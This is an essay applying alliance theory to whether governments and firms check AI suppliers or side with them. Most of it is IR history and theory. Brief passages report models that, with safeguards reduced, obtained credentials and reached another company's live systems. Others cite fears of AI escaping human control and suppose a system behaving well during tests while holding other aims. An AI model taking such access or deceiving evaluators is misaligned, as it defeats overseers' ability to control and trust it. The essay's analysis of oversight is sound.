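# Will institutions bandwagon with powerful AI systems instead of checking them?

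## The choice between checking a stronger power and joining it

In international relations, bandwagoning means siding with a stronger or more threatening power, out of fear or for gain. Its usual opposite is balancing, which means resisting such a power by building one's own strength or by allying with others against it. Scholars have argued for decades over whether states more often balance or bandwagon. The answer matters because, as Schweller (1994) explains in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, conquest brings no gain if neighbours unite against the conqueror, but each success makes the next one easier if they side with the conqueror instead.

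Governments, firms and publics now face a similar choice about increasingly capable AI systems and the companies and states behind them. They can check those systems by using real power to inspect, refuse, correct or stop them, or they can go along with them in return for safety or profit. Little scholarship addresses this question directly, so most answers have to extrapolate from the behaviour of states to that of other institutions, which is an imperfect comparison.

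A hypothetical ministry pays welfare benefits and relies on one company's AI model to sort the claims. Its contract gives it the right to inspect the model. The company dislikes inspections and lets customers know that those who cause less trouble will get the next model sooner. The ministry no longer has enough staff to process the claims by hand. It has to decide whether to enforce the inspection or let the matter drop.

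Both checking and joining have real-world examples. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, also allow it to appoint independent experts and request access to source code.

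Institutions' dependence on AI suppliers is just as real. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and public bodies in countries allied to the United States lost access without notice and had no claim under their contracts. The episode is not evidence that suppliers retaliate against inspectors, because the order came from a government, ostensibly over cyber security. But it does show how quickly a ministry can lose a service it depends on.

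### Realism, anarchy and neoclassical realism

The terms "balancing" and "bandwagoning" come from realism, a family of theories that treat politics among states as a constant struggle for power and security in a world of scarce resources and widespread uncertainty. Realists disagree about what states want. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that their first concern is to maintain their positions. Earlier realists distinguished status quo states, which mainly want to keep what they have, from revisionist states, which mainly want to gain more. Schweller revives that distinction in his theory.

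Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a ruler above states, not disorder. No world government can order a great power to leave its neighbour alone, so each state has to see to its own security. *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy* (Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman) calls anarchy a permissive cause of conflict, meaning that it makes conflict possible without causing any particular war. Anarchy holds only partly for institutions that deal with AI. A ministry and a domestic supplier are both subject to a parliament and courts, which can force the supplier to disclose its records. A ministry whose supplier is based abroad, under a more powerful government, is much closer to the position of a small state, so lessons from the history of alliances probably apply better to it.

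Gideon Rose, who coined the term "neoclassical realism" in 1998, argued that relative material power is the main driver of a country's foreign policy, but that it acts indirectly, through leaders' perceptions and the structure of the state. Taliaferro and colleagues describe an imperfect "transmission belt" between the pressures on a state and the policies it picks. They discuss Fareed Zakaria's work on the late nineteenth century, when the population and economy of the United States grew dramatically but the federal government was poor at extracting and mobilising resources. This delayed the country's emergence as a great power. States can similarly respond too weakly, or not at all, to a threat that is real and could be resisted, which scholars call underbalancing. So the balance of power between the benefits ministry and its supplier does not settle what the ministry will do. The minister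 may misjudge how hard the supplier is to replace, or the treasury may refuse to pay for inspectors.

### Five responses to a stronger power

States have more options than resisting a stronger power or joining it. The coalition that defeated Napoleon is a standard case of balancing. In 1813 Prussia and Austria joined Britain and Russia against France, and by February 1814 the allied forces were twice the size of the French. But Schweller argues that the coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states, several of which had been trying to side with him.

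Bavaria had done so eight years earlier, in a clear example of bandwagoning. In a treaty of August 1805, Napoleon promised to take every opportunity to increase the "power and splendour" of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria promised him 20,000 troops.

Buck-passing means leaving others to resist a threat. When Hitler's army occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Christensen and Snyder (1990) use this episode as an illustration in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* and give two motives for buck-passing. A state may want to avoid the burden of resisting, or it may hope to end up stronger after the other powers have weakened each other by fighting.

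A state that hedges keeps useful ties with rival powers to avoid committing to either. The best-known example is Southeast Asian governments facing a rising China. In *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, Kuik (2025) sees growing agreement that "hedging" describes their policy better than "balancing" or "bandwagoning". In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) calls hedging the most common behaviour of all states except the great powers when the future is uncertain. Whether that holds depends on how broadly the term is defined. Some analysts use it for any posture between balancing and bandwagoning, while others mean a specific mixture of economic engagement and fallback security measures (Haacke and Ciorciari 2022). *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) applies the idea to AI, presenting South Korea as a hedger in frontier technology because it depends on both China and the United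 States and would lose heavily by aligning with only one.

Finally, a state can stay neutral. Walt (1987) recounts in *The Origins of Alliances* that France went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join its side. Austria-Hungary stayed neutral, with some encouragement from Bismarck, and a key element of French strategy collapsed. A neutral state need not want the stronger power stopped, whereas a buck-passer wants others to stop it.

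It is often hard to tell from a state's behaviour alone which of these it is doing. Schweller asks whether Stalin signed his 1939 pact with Hitler to bandwagon and so divert an attack, or to pass the buck to Britain and France, and suspects that the two goals were the same. The behaviour of an agency that leaves its AI supplier alone is just as ambiguous.

### Three meanings of bandwagoning

Scholars also disagree about what "bandwagoning" means. For Waltz, a state bandwagons when it joins the stronger coalition and balances when it joins the weaker one. Stephen Walt defined bandwagoning by threat instead of strength, as "alignment with the source of danger". He later added that the joining state makes unequal concessions, accepts a subordinate role, and shows it is willing to support or tolerate illegitimate acts by the dominant ally.

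Schweller objects that this is closer to surrender. In ordinary speech, people climb on a bandwagon because it looks likely to win, and they may do so eagerly or out of resignation. When a state gives support only under coercion, he would rather call it capitulation. But the line between resignation and coercion is thin, and Schweller does not always keep to it. Elsewhere in the same article, he writes of smaller states that France "coerced into bandwagoning".

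The choice of definition changes how one classifies real cases. According to Walt, the American-led alliance had considerably greater capabilities during the Cold War than the Soviet Union and its allies. Taken literally, Waltz's wording would mean that a West European country that joined this alliance was bandwagoning. Walt would say that the country was balancing, because threat also depends on proximity, offensive capability and apparent intentions, and the Soviet Union was more threatening in those respects.

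Early in the War of the Spanish Succession, Italians who had no particular love for either the Bourbons or the Habsburgs went over to the Austrian side after its army beat the French at Chiari. They wanted to be with the winner, whoever that was, and feared ending up with the loser. Schweller counts this as bandwagoning, but whether it fits Walt's definition is doubtful, since neither side was plainly the greater threat.

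A ministry might drop its inspection of an AI supplier because it fears losing the service, wants the next model early, or expects the supplier to dominate the market and sees no point in a quarrel. A definition of bandwagoning limited to threats would miss the last two reasons. A broader definition, siding with the stronger or more threatening power from fear or for gain, covers all three but groups together motives that may call for different remedies.

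### Joining a system and joining its controller

An institution that gives way on AI may be giving way to the AI system itself or to its controller, the company, government or person able to direct it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the two cases at their most extreme. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy. If the system escaped human control, it might itself become "the hierarch". Other institutions would know the first situation from history, at least in outline, because the power at the top would still be a state, but they have no experience of an AI system in that position.

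Confusing an AI system with the people who control it can obscure their responsibility. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press coverage said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject that description because it shifts attention from human failures, namely the decision to disable the safeguards and the failure to isolate the test adequately. Their objection to how this incident was described does not rule out the loss of control that Rendall and colleagues fear from far more capable systems.

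As long as someone can direct an AI system, the threats and rewards come from them. Bandwagoning with the system itself, in the full sense, would require the system to be able to reward or punish independently. An official who accepts a model's answers without using the ability to question them is deferring to it, which may involve no bargain with anyone. Deference is still worth tracking alongside bandwagoning because it weakens the same powers of control. The table illustrates each combination.

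| Who joins | Joining the controller | Joining the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| States | A government sides with a leading AI power in return for access to its models | Commanders or ministers stop overruling a system's recommendations |
| Agencies | A ministry drops an inspection to keep its supplier friendly | Caseworkers approve whatever the model proposes |
| Firms | A company gives up its alternative supplier in return for early access | Managers let AI agents run operations that nobody is ready to halt |
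| Publics | Voters stop demanding scrutiny of a leader or company that promises them AI's benefits | People follow a system's advice against their own judgement |

### Telling joining from ordinary adoption

Most institutions that use AI are not bandwagoning. A hospital that buys a good diagnostic model has made a purchase, even if the seller is enormous. The alliance literature has no test for software contracts, but its definitions suggest that an institution is bandwagoning if it has given up, or stopped using, its power to inspect, refuse or stop the system, or to switch suppliers, in return for safety or gain.

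Whether the benefits ministry has joined the stronger power or only adopted its technology depends on how it uses its right of inspection. If it inspects the model, finds it sound and renews the contract, it has adopted the technology and kept its powers. If it shelves the inspection after a hint that service might suffer, it has joined out of fear. If it waives the right in exchange for a discount or early access, it has joined for gain. If it waits for the European Commission to inspect the same model, it is passing the buck, and if it pays a second supplier so that it can leave the first, it is hedging. A ministry that never had a right of inspection, or has no one competent to carry one out, has a different serious problem, because it had no working power to trade away.

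Two parts of the test are hard to apply from outside. An outsider may not be able to tell whether an unused power has lapsed or its holder is saving it for a case that deserves it. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so a few months without enforcement would prove little. The words "in return for" are even harder to apply, because they require evidence of an exchange, and suppliers rarely put threats in writing. A ministry may also lose its independence gradually, without making a deal, as experienced staff leave and old software goes out of use. This dependence makes later bandwagoning more likely, but it does not yet count as bandwagoning under this test.

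Some institutions can also switch suppliers more easily than others. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on infrastructure they control, and keep open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, as a hedge. The value of that hedge depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap reflects maximum capability rather than the service an ordinary customer gets. A cyber-defence agency might still lose considerable capability by switching to the open model, while a ministry sorting benefit claims might notice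 little difference.

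## Joining out of fear, and how often states have done it

A ministry joins its AI supplier out of fear if it shelves an inspection because the supplier hinted that service might suffer. Stephen Walt's work on alliances is the standard account of when states join a threatening power, and he mainly concluded that they seldom do. If that also held for other institutions, AI companies could expect more resistance as they became more threatening. But Walt's critics, and studies of periods he did not cover, give reasons to doubt that even states resist so reliably.

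### Threat rather than power

Kenneth Waltz expected states to ally against the strongest state, while Walt expected them to ally against the most threatening one. In *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, Walt (1988) argues that threat depends on a state's power, its geographic proximity, its offensive capability and what other governments believe it intends to do. Power means total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces. Proximity matters because a neighbour can attack more easily than a distant country. Offensive capability is the ability to invade or coerce others, which a large economy does not automatically provide. Walt predicts that when two states are equally powerful, others will ally against the one that looks more aggressive.

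Walt supports this with the size of the coalitions in the two world wars. Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of world industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the Allied share rose to 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. Western Europe's Cold War alliance with the United States fits the same pattern, since in 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent. Many of these countries joined the stronger side, which they would not have done if states simply opposed whichever side was strongest. Walt argues that Germany's aggression made it more dangerous than its resources alone would suggest.

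These totals are weaker evidence than they look, because they add up whole coalitions after the fact. A Belgian or Polish government had to deal with the German army next door and could not count on American factories, because the United States might enter the war only years later, if at all. This supports Walt's view that proximity matters, but it also means the totals do not show that each government knowingly chose the stronger side.

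Walt and Waltz give similar reasons for expecting states to resist a dangerous power. Waltz argues that secondary states are safer on the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. They are also more appreciated there, since a weak coalition needs each new member more. Walt adds that joining a dangerous power means trusting it, because the joiner adds to that power's resources and then depends on its restraint, which may not last. But Waltz's argument assumes that the weaker side can gather enough strength to deter an attack. If it can't, states have much less reason to join it.

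Walt names three circumstances in which a state is more likely to join a power it fears. A very weak state adds little to a coalition against that power and may fall before help arrives, so it may try appeasement instead. A state with no available allies has to resist alone or give in. When a war is nearly decided, governments that have stayed out or wavered want to be on the winning side when the peace terms are settled.

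Walt points out that if joining were common, empires would be easy to build but also fragile, because a minor setback could start a wave of defections. According to graduate students' notes on his 1987 book, archived as Wikisum's *Walt*, states that resist a common enemy have their own reasons to fight, so their promises to each other are fairly credible. But a state that joins the power it fears needs that power to make some sacrifice as proof that it will not turn on its new ally.

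Many U.S. officials in the Cold War assumed that allies would join the other side at the first sign of American weakness. General Bernard Rogers, a former supreme allied commander in Europe, warned that if the United States withdrew 100,000 troops, European members of NATO would start to accommodate the East. Walt found no persuasive evidence in the work of writers who argued that states generally behave this way.

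### The evidence from the Middle East and Iran

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt tested his theory mainly on the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He wanted a region outside Europe because theories of alliances drew so heavily on the European great powers. Middle Eastern governments also changed partners often, which gave him many decisions to compare. He identified 36 alliances, involving 86 national decisions to join. Balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, which he found mainly among weak and isolated states. Governments in the region worried more about each other than about the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, and they formed most of their alliances in response to a threat from another Middle Eastern state, as Walt's emphasis on proximity would suggest.

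But a count of alliances can miss other ways of giving in. A government that stopped opposing a neighbour out of fear, without signing anything or offering any help, would not appear among the 86 decisions. Schweller also objects that a study of how states respond to threats will leave out those that join for gain.

Walt's 1988 article extended the test to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran in 1946 is especially useful because it met two of the three conditions for joining. It was weak and had no ally it could count on. Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran after British and American troops left, and rebel governments held Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. Prime Minister Ahmad Qavam went to Moscow in March and refused Stalin's offer of a partial withdrawal. He agreed to an oil deal, but linked it to a complete withdrawal and to approval by a parliament that Iran could not elect while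 Soviet troops remained. In August he invited three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into his cabinet. The parliament later rejected the oil deal.

Qavam and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador in August and September what help they could expect, and received cautious answers. They turned against the Tudeh anyway. The Shah ordered the party out of the cabinet on 17 October, and the United States did not announce until 28 October that it would sell Iran several million dollars' worth of military equipment. The Iranian government then went ahead with its plan to retake Azerbaijan.

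Walt concludes that Iran's decision to resist did not depend much on American promises. Several other accounts give more credit to the ambassador, who privately urged Qavam on 11 October to move against the party and took the same message to the Shah on 14 October. How the case is classified also depends on the date. An observer in August 1946, seeing an oil deal with Moscow and communists in the cabinet, could reasonably have said that Iran was bandwagoning, but two months later it was plainly balancing.

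### Leaders with enemies at home

Walt's theory mostly treats a state as a single actor facing foreign threats, but many leaders have more to fear from a coup or a rebellion. Deborah Larson argued in 1991 that rulers of states with weak institutions may side with a threatening foreign power to stay in office. The alliance can undercut their domestic rivals and end foreign support for subversion. It can also make a shaky government look invincible by letting it share in the stronger power's victories.

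Steven David made a related argument the same year about leaders in the Third World. He described "omnibalancing", in which a leader weighs all threats, internal and external, and resists the most urgent one, which can mean appeasing a less urgent enemy. One of his cases was Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia, who turned to the Soviet Union in the 1970s although it had been arming Somalia, Ethiopia's rival. From Mengistu's point of view, he was getting help against enemies who might kill him, though he seems to have joined a dangerous power if one looks only at relations between states.

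In 1992, Robert Kaufman challenged Walt's theory using Europe in the 1930s, and Walt defended it in a reply that year. If states reliably balance against threats, they should have combined against Hitler early, but the democracies hesitated and several smaller states came to terms with Germany. Walt explains that governments were unsure what Hitler wanted. He had already written in 1988 that the sluggish response "vanished once events dispelled any confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims". This explanation fits Britain fairly well, which offered Poland a guarantee within weeks of the German occupation of Prague in March 1939.

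However, the same explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because one can blame any delay in balancing on leaders' failure to perceive the threat. Walt acknowledges that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but rightly says that a balance of power is too. Testing the theory still requires evidence of what leaders believed before they acted, rather than a guess based on what they did.

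The case of Iran supports Walt's reply to Larson and David, because its weak government resisted the foreign power that backed its strong domestic opponents. But in 1946 the Shah's foreign and domestic enemies were on the same side, so by acting against the Tudeh he was also resisting Moscow. The theories' predictions differ when a foreign power can offer to abandon a ruler's domestic enemies or help defeat them. Larson and David expect the ruler to be tempted to join that power, whereas Walt's four components of threat leave out the ruler's domestic position.

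A more recent statistical test supports the critics. Carter (2022), in *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, found that weak states ally with neighbouring regional aggressors when they face an external threat, especially if they also face political strife at home. The link between proximity and joining conflicts with a simple reading of Walt, who treats proximity as a source of threat and expects states to resist threats. His exception for very weak states explains part of this finding. Some of the alliances might even count as balancing by his definition, if the external threat came from a country other than the aggressor. Carter advises states that want to preserve the existing order to find unstable weak states early and help them build up their bureaucracies, which makes sense if joining often starts with a government that cannot cope on its own.

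### Five centuries of Europe and a longer record elsewhere

Walt's Middle Eastern study covered 25 years, while Jack Levy and William Thompson studied Europe from 1495 to 1999. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, reports their finding that the great powers tended to form coalitions against a continental power once it had about a third of the military resources in the system. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, add that the great powers did not systematically do this when the leading land power was weaker than that.

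*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares coalitions in Europe with coalitions in the global maritime system over the same five centuries. States balanced often in Europe and much less often at sea. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states formed more and larger alliances with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. When states did resist a leading sea power, they were usually reacting to something specific it had done rather than to its overall strength.

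Fiammenghi disputes part of this result. Levy and Thompson treat Portugal and the Netherlands as leading global powers in their day, but he says neither was close to dominating anyone, so other states had no reason to combine against them. His objection is reasonable for the early centuries but has less force for Britain in the nineteenth century or the United States after 1945. Levy and Thompson themselves acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the European and maritime patterns come from a distinctive set of arrangements and probably do not generalise to other systems.

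In a 1994 article, the historian Paul Schroeder rejected the claim that balancing is the usual response even within Europe. He argued that states threatened by a stronger power often hid from it, joined it, or tried to "transcend" the conflict by settling it through shared rules or institutions. The Napoleonic Wars were one of his main examples. Rosecrance and Lo reached a similar conclusion in *Balancing, Stability, and War* (1996). They judged the danger from Napoleon to be at least as great as the danger from the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1989, but found that states balanced only against the Soviet Union. The coalition of 1813 and 1814 is an obvious exception, although it formed only after many states had spent years fighting alongside Napoleon or submitting to him.

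The case for balancing is weaker still outside modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of a joint project by historians and political scientists. The fuller version is a book from the same year, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), which contains eight case studies, from Assyria, ancient India and the Greek city-states to Rome, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. (This Kaufman is Stuart, not Walt's critic Robert.) The researchers wanted cases that had not been used to develop balance-of-power theory, since evidence from modern Europe could not show that the theory applied elsewhere. In these cases one state rose to dominate the others "over and over again".

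Eight cases might be unrepresentative, so the editors also compiled figures on more than forty systems over 7,500 years, according to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019). The 7,500 years presumably count overlapping systems separately, since no state is that old. Balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common. Most systems moved towards domination by one power over time, but no power ever dominated Europe. One reason may be that new powers, notably Russia and the United States, kept entering from the edges, as Kaufman and colleagues point out.

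The findings conflict with Walt's partly because the two projects define balancing differently. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the whole system. They count an alliance with that state against a local rival as bandwagoning. In the 730s BC, for example, Damascus and Israel attacked King Ahaz of Judah, and he paid Assyria to attack them. Ahaz was balancing against the nearer danger under Walt's approach, but under Kaufman and colleagues' definition he was bandwagoning with a future hegemon, a state able to control the foreign policy of others. Assyria conquered Damascus and then Israel, and Judah became its vassal. The states in a region can therefore each act sensibly against their most pressing threat and still collectively help one power dominate them all.

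Domination did not always rest on fear, either. According to an article published by Oxford University Press, lasting hegemons also needed legitimacy, some common institutions and a sense of when to stop expanding. China mostly refrained from conquering Korea, Japan and Vietnam, and managed relations with them through ceremony and exchanges of gifts for tribute. But the article overstates its case in saying that China never relapsed into a struggle among several states after 221 BC. China broke up for long periods, for example after the Han dynasty fell in AD 220.

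In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that the evidence contradicted the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory. He thought a weak version might hold, as long as it did not assume that balancing produces a balance. This seems about right. States often resist, but across history their resistance has failed to prevent domination about as often as it has succeeded.

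### The security curve

Fiammenghi doubts that counting states is the right way to tell whether they mostly balance or bandwagon. Austria fought France almost alone in 1809, and Russia faced Napoleon's invasion alone in 1812, apart from the war in Spain and Portugal. Many smaller states sided with France. A count would show bandwagoning as the dominant response, even though Denmark and Saxony mattered much less to France's survival than Austria, Britain and Russia did. Fiammenghi therefore measures the net effect of all states' choices on the rising state's security, which he defines as its probability of survival. He plots that security against the rising state's share of the power in the system.

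At first, a state becomes safer on balance as its power grows, with some states opposing it and others joining it. A weak state has little to offer as an ally, so its partners welcome its growing strength. Its adversaries may dislike the change, but organising a joint response would take more effort than the danger warrants.

The gains shrink once the coalition can deter attack. Its members then gain little from further growth by their leader, while the leader's control over them keeps increasing. Some allies begin to fear the leader more than the common enemy and leave. Neutral states realise that they will have to submit if one side wins completely, so they give up their neutrality. Eventually the losses outweigh the leader's added strength. Fiammenghi calls this turning point the security threshold and, using Levy and Thompson's result, places it at about one-third of the system's military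 capabilities for a European land power.

Between this threshold and the next, more power makes the state less safe. Germany was stronger in 1908 than in 1887, but less safe. In 1887 Bismarck's agreements had protected it. By 1908 France had hardened its attitude, Britain had given up its isolation, and Russia had turned its alliance with France against Germany.

If the state keeps growing despite this, it reaches what Fiammenghi calls the absolute security threshold, beyond which no coalition can defeat it. In principle this is 50 percent of all capabilities, because the other states combined then have no more than the hegemon. But alliances are hard to organise, so he puts it at about 45 percent. Past that point resistance is hopeless, so the remaining states bandwagon and the hegemon's security rises again.

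The two thresholds are only about 12 percentage points apart, so on these numbers the period in which others can effectively resist could be short. Fiammenghi accepts that a very fast rise might leave no time for a coalition to form. He also thinks a state in the dangerous middle part of the curve can reasonably push on instead of retreating. It can try to soften resistance by hiding its ambitions, spreading an attractive ideology, or paying other states. His main example of payment is American aid for European recovery after the Second World War.

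Fiammenghi expects these payments to rise as the hegemon moves into the dangerous zone and to shrink after it passes the second threshold, when it no longer needs anyone's consent. If the other states foresee this, they have good reason to resist while they still can, even if it means giving up the payments. But if they resist despite being paid, the money is wasted, so the hegemon might not pay at all. He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can sustain cooperation only if each expects future rounds, but here the stronger player can end the game.

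The curve helps reconcile claims that seem to contradict each other. Bandwagoning can be common at both ends and balancing in the middle, so studies of different stages will find different behaviour. But Fiammenghi did not derive his two numbers from a test of the curve. The first comes from a study of European land powers, and the second is a figure William Thompson used to describe a system close to domination by one power. Fiammenghi admits that the first looks somewhat arbitrary and should be higher where there are only two great powers.

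The curve also does not separate fear from contentment. Fiammenghi uses it to explain why nobody formed a coalition against the United States after the Soviet collapse, by which time he thinks it had passed the second threshold. Yet he also writes that American strength was not the main reason European countries did not resist. They did not see the United States as a threat and were happy to let it pay for part of their defence.

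### What the four components of threat predict for AI

Walt's theory does not cover AI, so any prediction has to be inferred from how states behave. Total power suggests that institutions will try to check the largest controllers, but Fiammenghi's curve suggests they may stop once resistance looks hopeless. That point could come well before one controller has 45 percent of the world's AI resources, because several weaker models do not add up to a stronger one the way several armies can. Proximity matters much less, since a company can serve or cut off a ministry on another continent as easily as one across the street. Dependence is the closest substitute, but it gives a ministry a reason to resist while reducing its ability to do so. Offensive capability, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer networks, should alarm governments that can defend themselves and push weaker ones towards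 whoever can protect them. Perceived intentions are the hardest component to apply. A company that mainly wants customers may look more like one of Levy and Thompson's sea powers than like Napoleon, so its growth could attract partners until it does something specific that alarms them. But a new owner or a government order can change what a company does with its systems. If an AI system had aims of its own, outsiders would find its intentions even harder to judge, because it could behave well during tests without sharing its controller's goals.

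## Joining for gain

The benefits ministry might also drop its inspection for a discount, even if its supplier had made no threat. Walt's theory, in which states respond to danger, does not cover such a bargain. Schweller thinks states balance to avoid losing what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, so only balancing requires a serious external threat. He also believes bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest, because resisting a strong power requires great sacrifices and joining one rarely does.

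In 1670, Charles II of England agreed to join Louis XIV of France in attacking the Dutch two years later, and Louis promised him £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary in return. Louis offered rewards to nearly all the powers that had previously opposed him, including Sweden and several German princes.

### The case against Walt's evidence

Schweller argues that Walt was bound to find mostly balancing because every state in the two regions he studied faced an external threat throughout the period. By Walt's definitions, a state that felt safe and joined a stronger power to gain territory was neither balancing nor bandwagoning. Schweller borrows a comparison from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers: almost everyone in a burning house will run for the exits. Their running is little evidence of what they would do on an ordinary day. A harder test of balancing would examine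 whether states that nobody directly threatened still opposed an aggressor to protect their long-term security.

The criticism is fair to the extent that Walt claimed balancing "predominates in international politics", which his cases cannot show. But Walt did consider rewards. He tested whether economic and military aid drew Middle Eastern states into alliances, and found that aid had little effect by itself. Schweller's evidence is also selective. He collects examples from five centuries of states joining for gain, but does not count the states that turned down similar offers.

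Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), count 87 voluntary entries into wars already under way since 1816, and classify 51 as bandwagoning and 36 as balancing. This supports Schweller on how common bandwagoning is, at least in wartime, but it reveals less about motives, because the 51 cases mix greed with fear. In 25 of them the joiner's main aim was territory, but these include states that joined so that the winner would not seize their own land. In the other 26 the joiner wanted something else, such as aid or better relations with a great power, and a state may want better relations partly to avoid becoming a target.

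### Four kinds of joining

In the most predatory kind of bandwagoning, which Schweller calls "jackal" bandwagoning, a state with limited ambitions follows a more aggressive one to share the spoils. Italy did this when it declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly won. Mussolini had decided years earlier that Germany had more to offer him than Britain and France did, because Hitler supported his goal of turning the Mediterranean into an "Italian Lake". Schweller calls this predatory buck-passing, because the jackal leaves the work of conquest, rather than defence, to others. The leading aggressor may reward a jackal whose help it doesn't need. Hitler let Hungary take parts of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939 largely to keep it out of any coalition against him.

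States pile on when they join the winning side at the end of a war. The Soviet Union attacked Japan in August 1945 to share in the occupation. Some states pile on because they fear punishment by the victors, and Schweller counts Turkey among them. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945, after the Allies had decided that only countries that entered the war by 1 March could attend the conference that would organise the United Nations. Schweller writes that the Allies coerced Turkey, so this is another case that blurs his line between bandwagoning and capitulation.

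Schweller also classifies the 1991 coalition against Iraq as piling on, because it was overwhelmingly stronger than its opponent. Savic and Shirkey, however, classify nine of the twelve states that joined as balancing, because they mainly wanted to restore the status quo. They classify only Egypt, Morocco and Syria as bandwagoning. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since Schweller's label depends on the odds of victory and theirs depends on the purpose of joining.

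A state may also join a power or movement because it looks like the "wave of the future". Germany's victories in May 1940 persuaded Japan to give up neutrality and side with the Axis. German prestige rose among the Japanese public, and the French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia suddenly seemed within reach. A catchphrase of the day was "Don't miss the bus". The American diplomat George Kennan worried about a similar effect in 1947, when he wrote that some people joined the communist movement mainly because they believed it was "the coming thing".

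In the domino effect, an outside event starts a chain reaction among closely connected countries. American officials used this image to justify containing communism, but Schweller gives a peaceful example. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached an agreement in 1993, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were each reportedly seeking one too. Jordan signed a peace treaty the next year, but Syria and Lebanon did not that decade. The boundary between dominoes and waves of the future is blurry. Schweller discusses the East European revolutions of 1989 as a wave, but quotes another scholar who called them the only widespread domino effect on record.

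### Positive and negative feedback

Schweller uses terms from systems theory to explain why it matters whether balancing or bandwagoning prevails. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. Balancing is negative feedback because a state's gains provoke opposition that limits or reverses them. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as bandwagoning does when a victory attracts partners whose support makes the next victory easier.

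Machiavelli gave the example of the Venetians, who invited the French king Louis XII into Italy because they hoped to gain a few cities in Lombardy. Once he had taken Lombardy, Genoa yielded, Florence became his friend, and many smaller rulers and cities offered him their friendship. By Machiavelli's account, the Venetians had made him ruler of two-thirds of Italy.

The positive feedback from bandwagoning makes the international system less stable when states join an aggressor, but more stable when they join a strong coalition defending a peaceful order. Schweller therefore thinks stability depends on whether the states satisfied with the existing order are stronger than those that want to change it.

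### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller separates satisfied states from dissatisfied ones by comparing two quantities, each ranging from 0 to some maximum, n. The first, x, is how much a state would sacrifice to gain more of what it values, and the second, y, is how much it would sacrifice to defend what it already has. The state's interest is x − y, which ranges from −n to n. It is positive if the state cares more about gaining than about keeping what it has, and negative if the reverse is true.

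He names four types of state along this scale. The table illustrates them with invented numbers and a maximum of 10.

| Type | x | y | x − y | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances, or passes the buck if others seem willing to resist |
| Lamb | 2 | 3 | −1 | Appeases, follows a trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 9 | 7 | +2 | Joins a likely winner to share the gains |
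| Wolf | 10 | 1 | +9 | Takes great risks to expand |

Lions are usually great powers that helped create the existing order and benefit from it. Lambs are weak or internally divided, and some of them keep away from more directly threatened states in the hope that the aggressor will attack them last. By then the aggressor may have exhausted itself, or stronger states may have united against it. Jackals want more but would hate to lose what they have, so they avoid risks and wait for opportunities. Wolves are the states that others join, so they do not join bandwagons themselves. In August 1939 Hitler told his commanders that Germany had nothing to lose and everything to gain.

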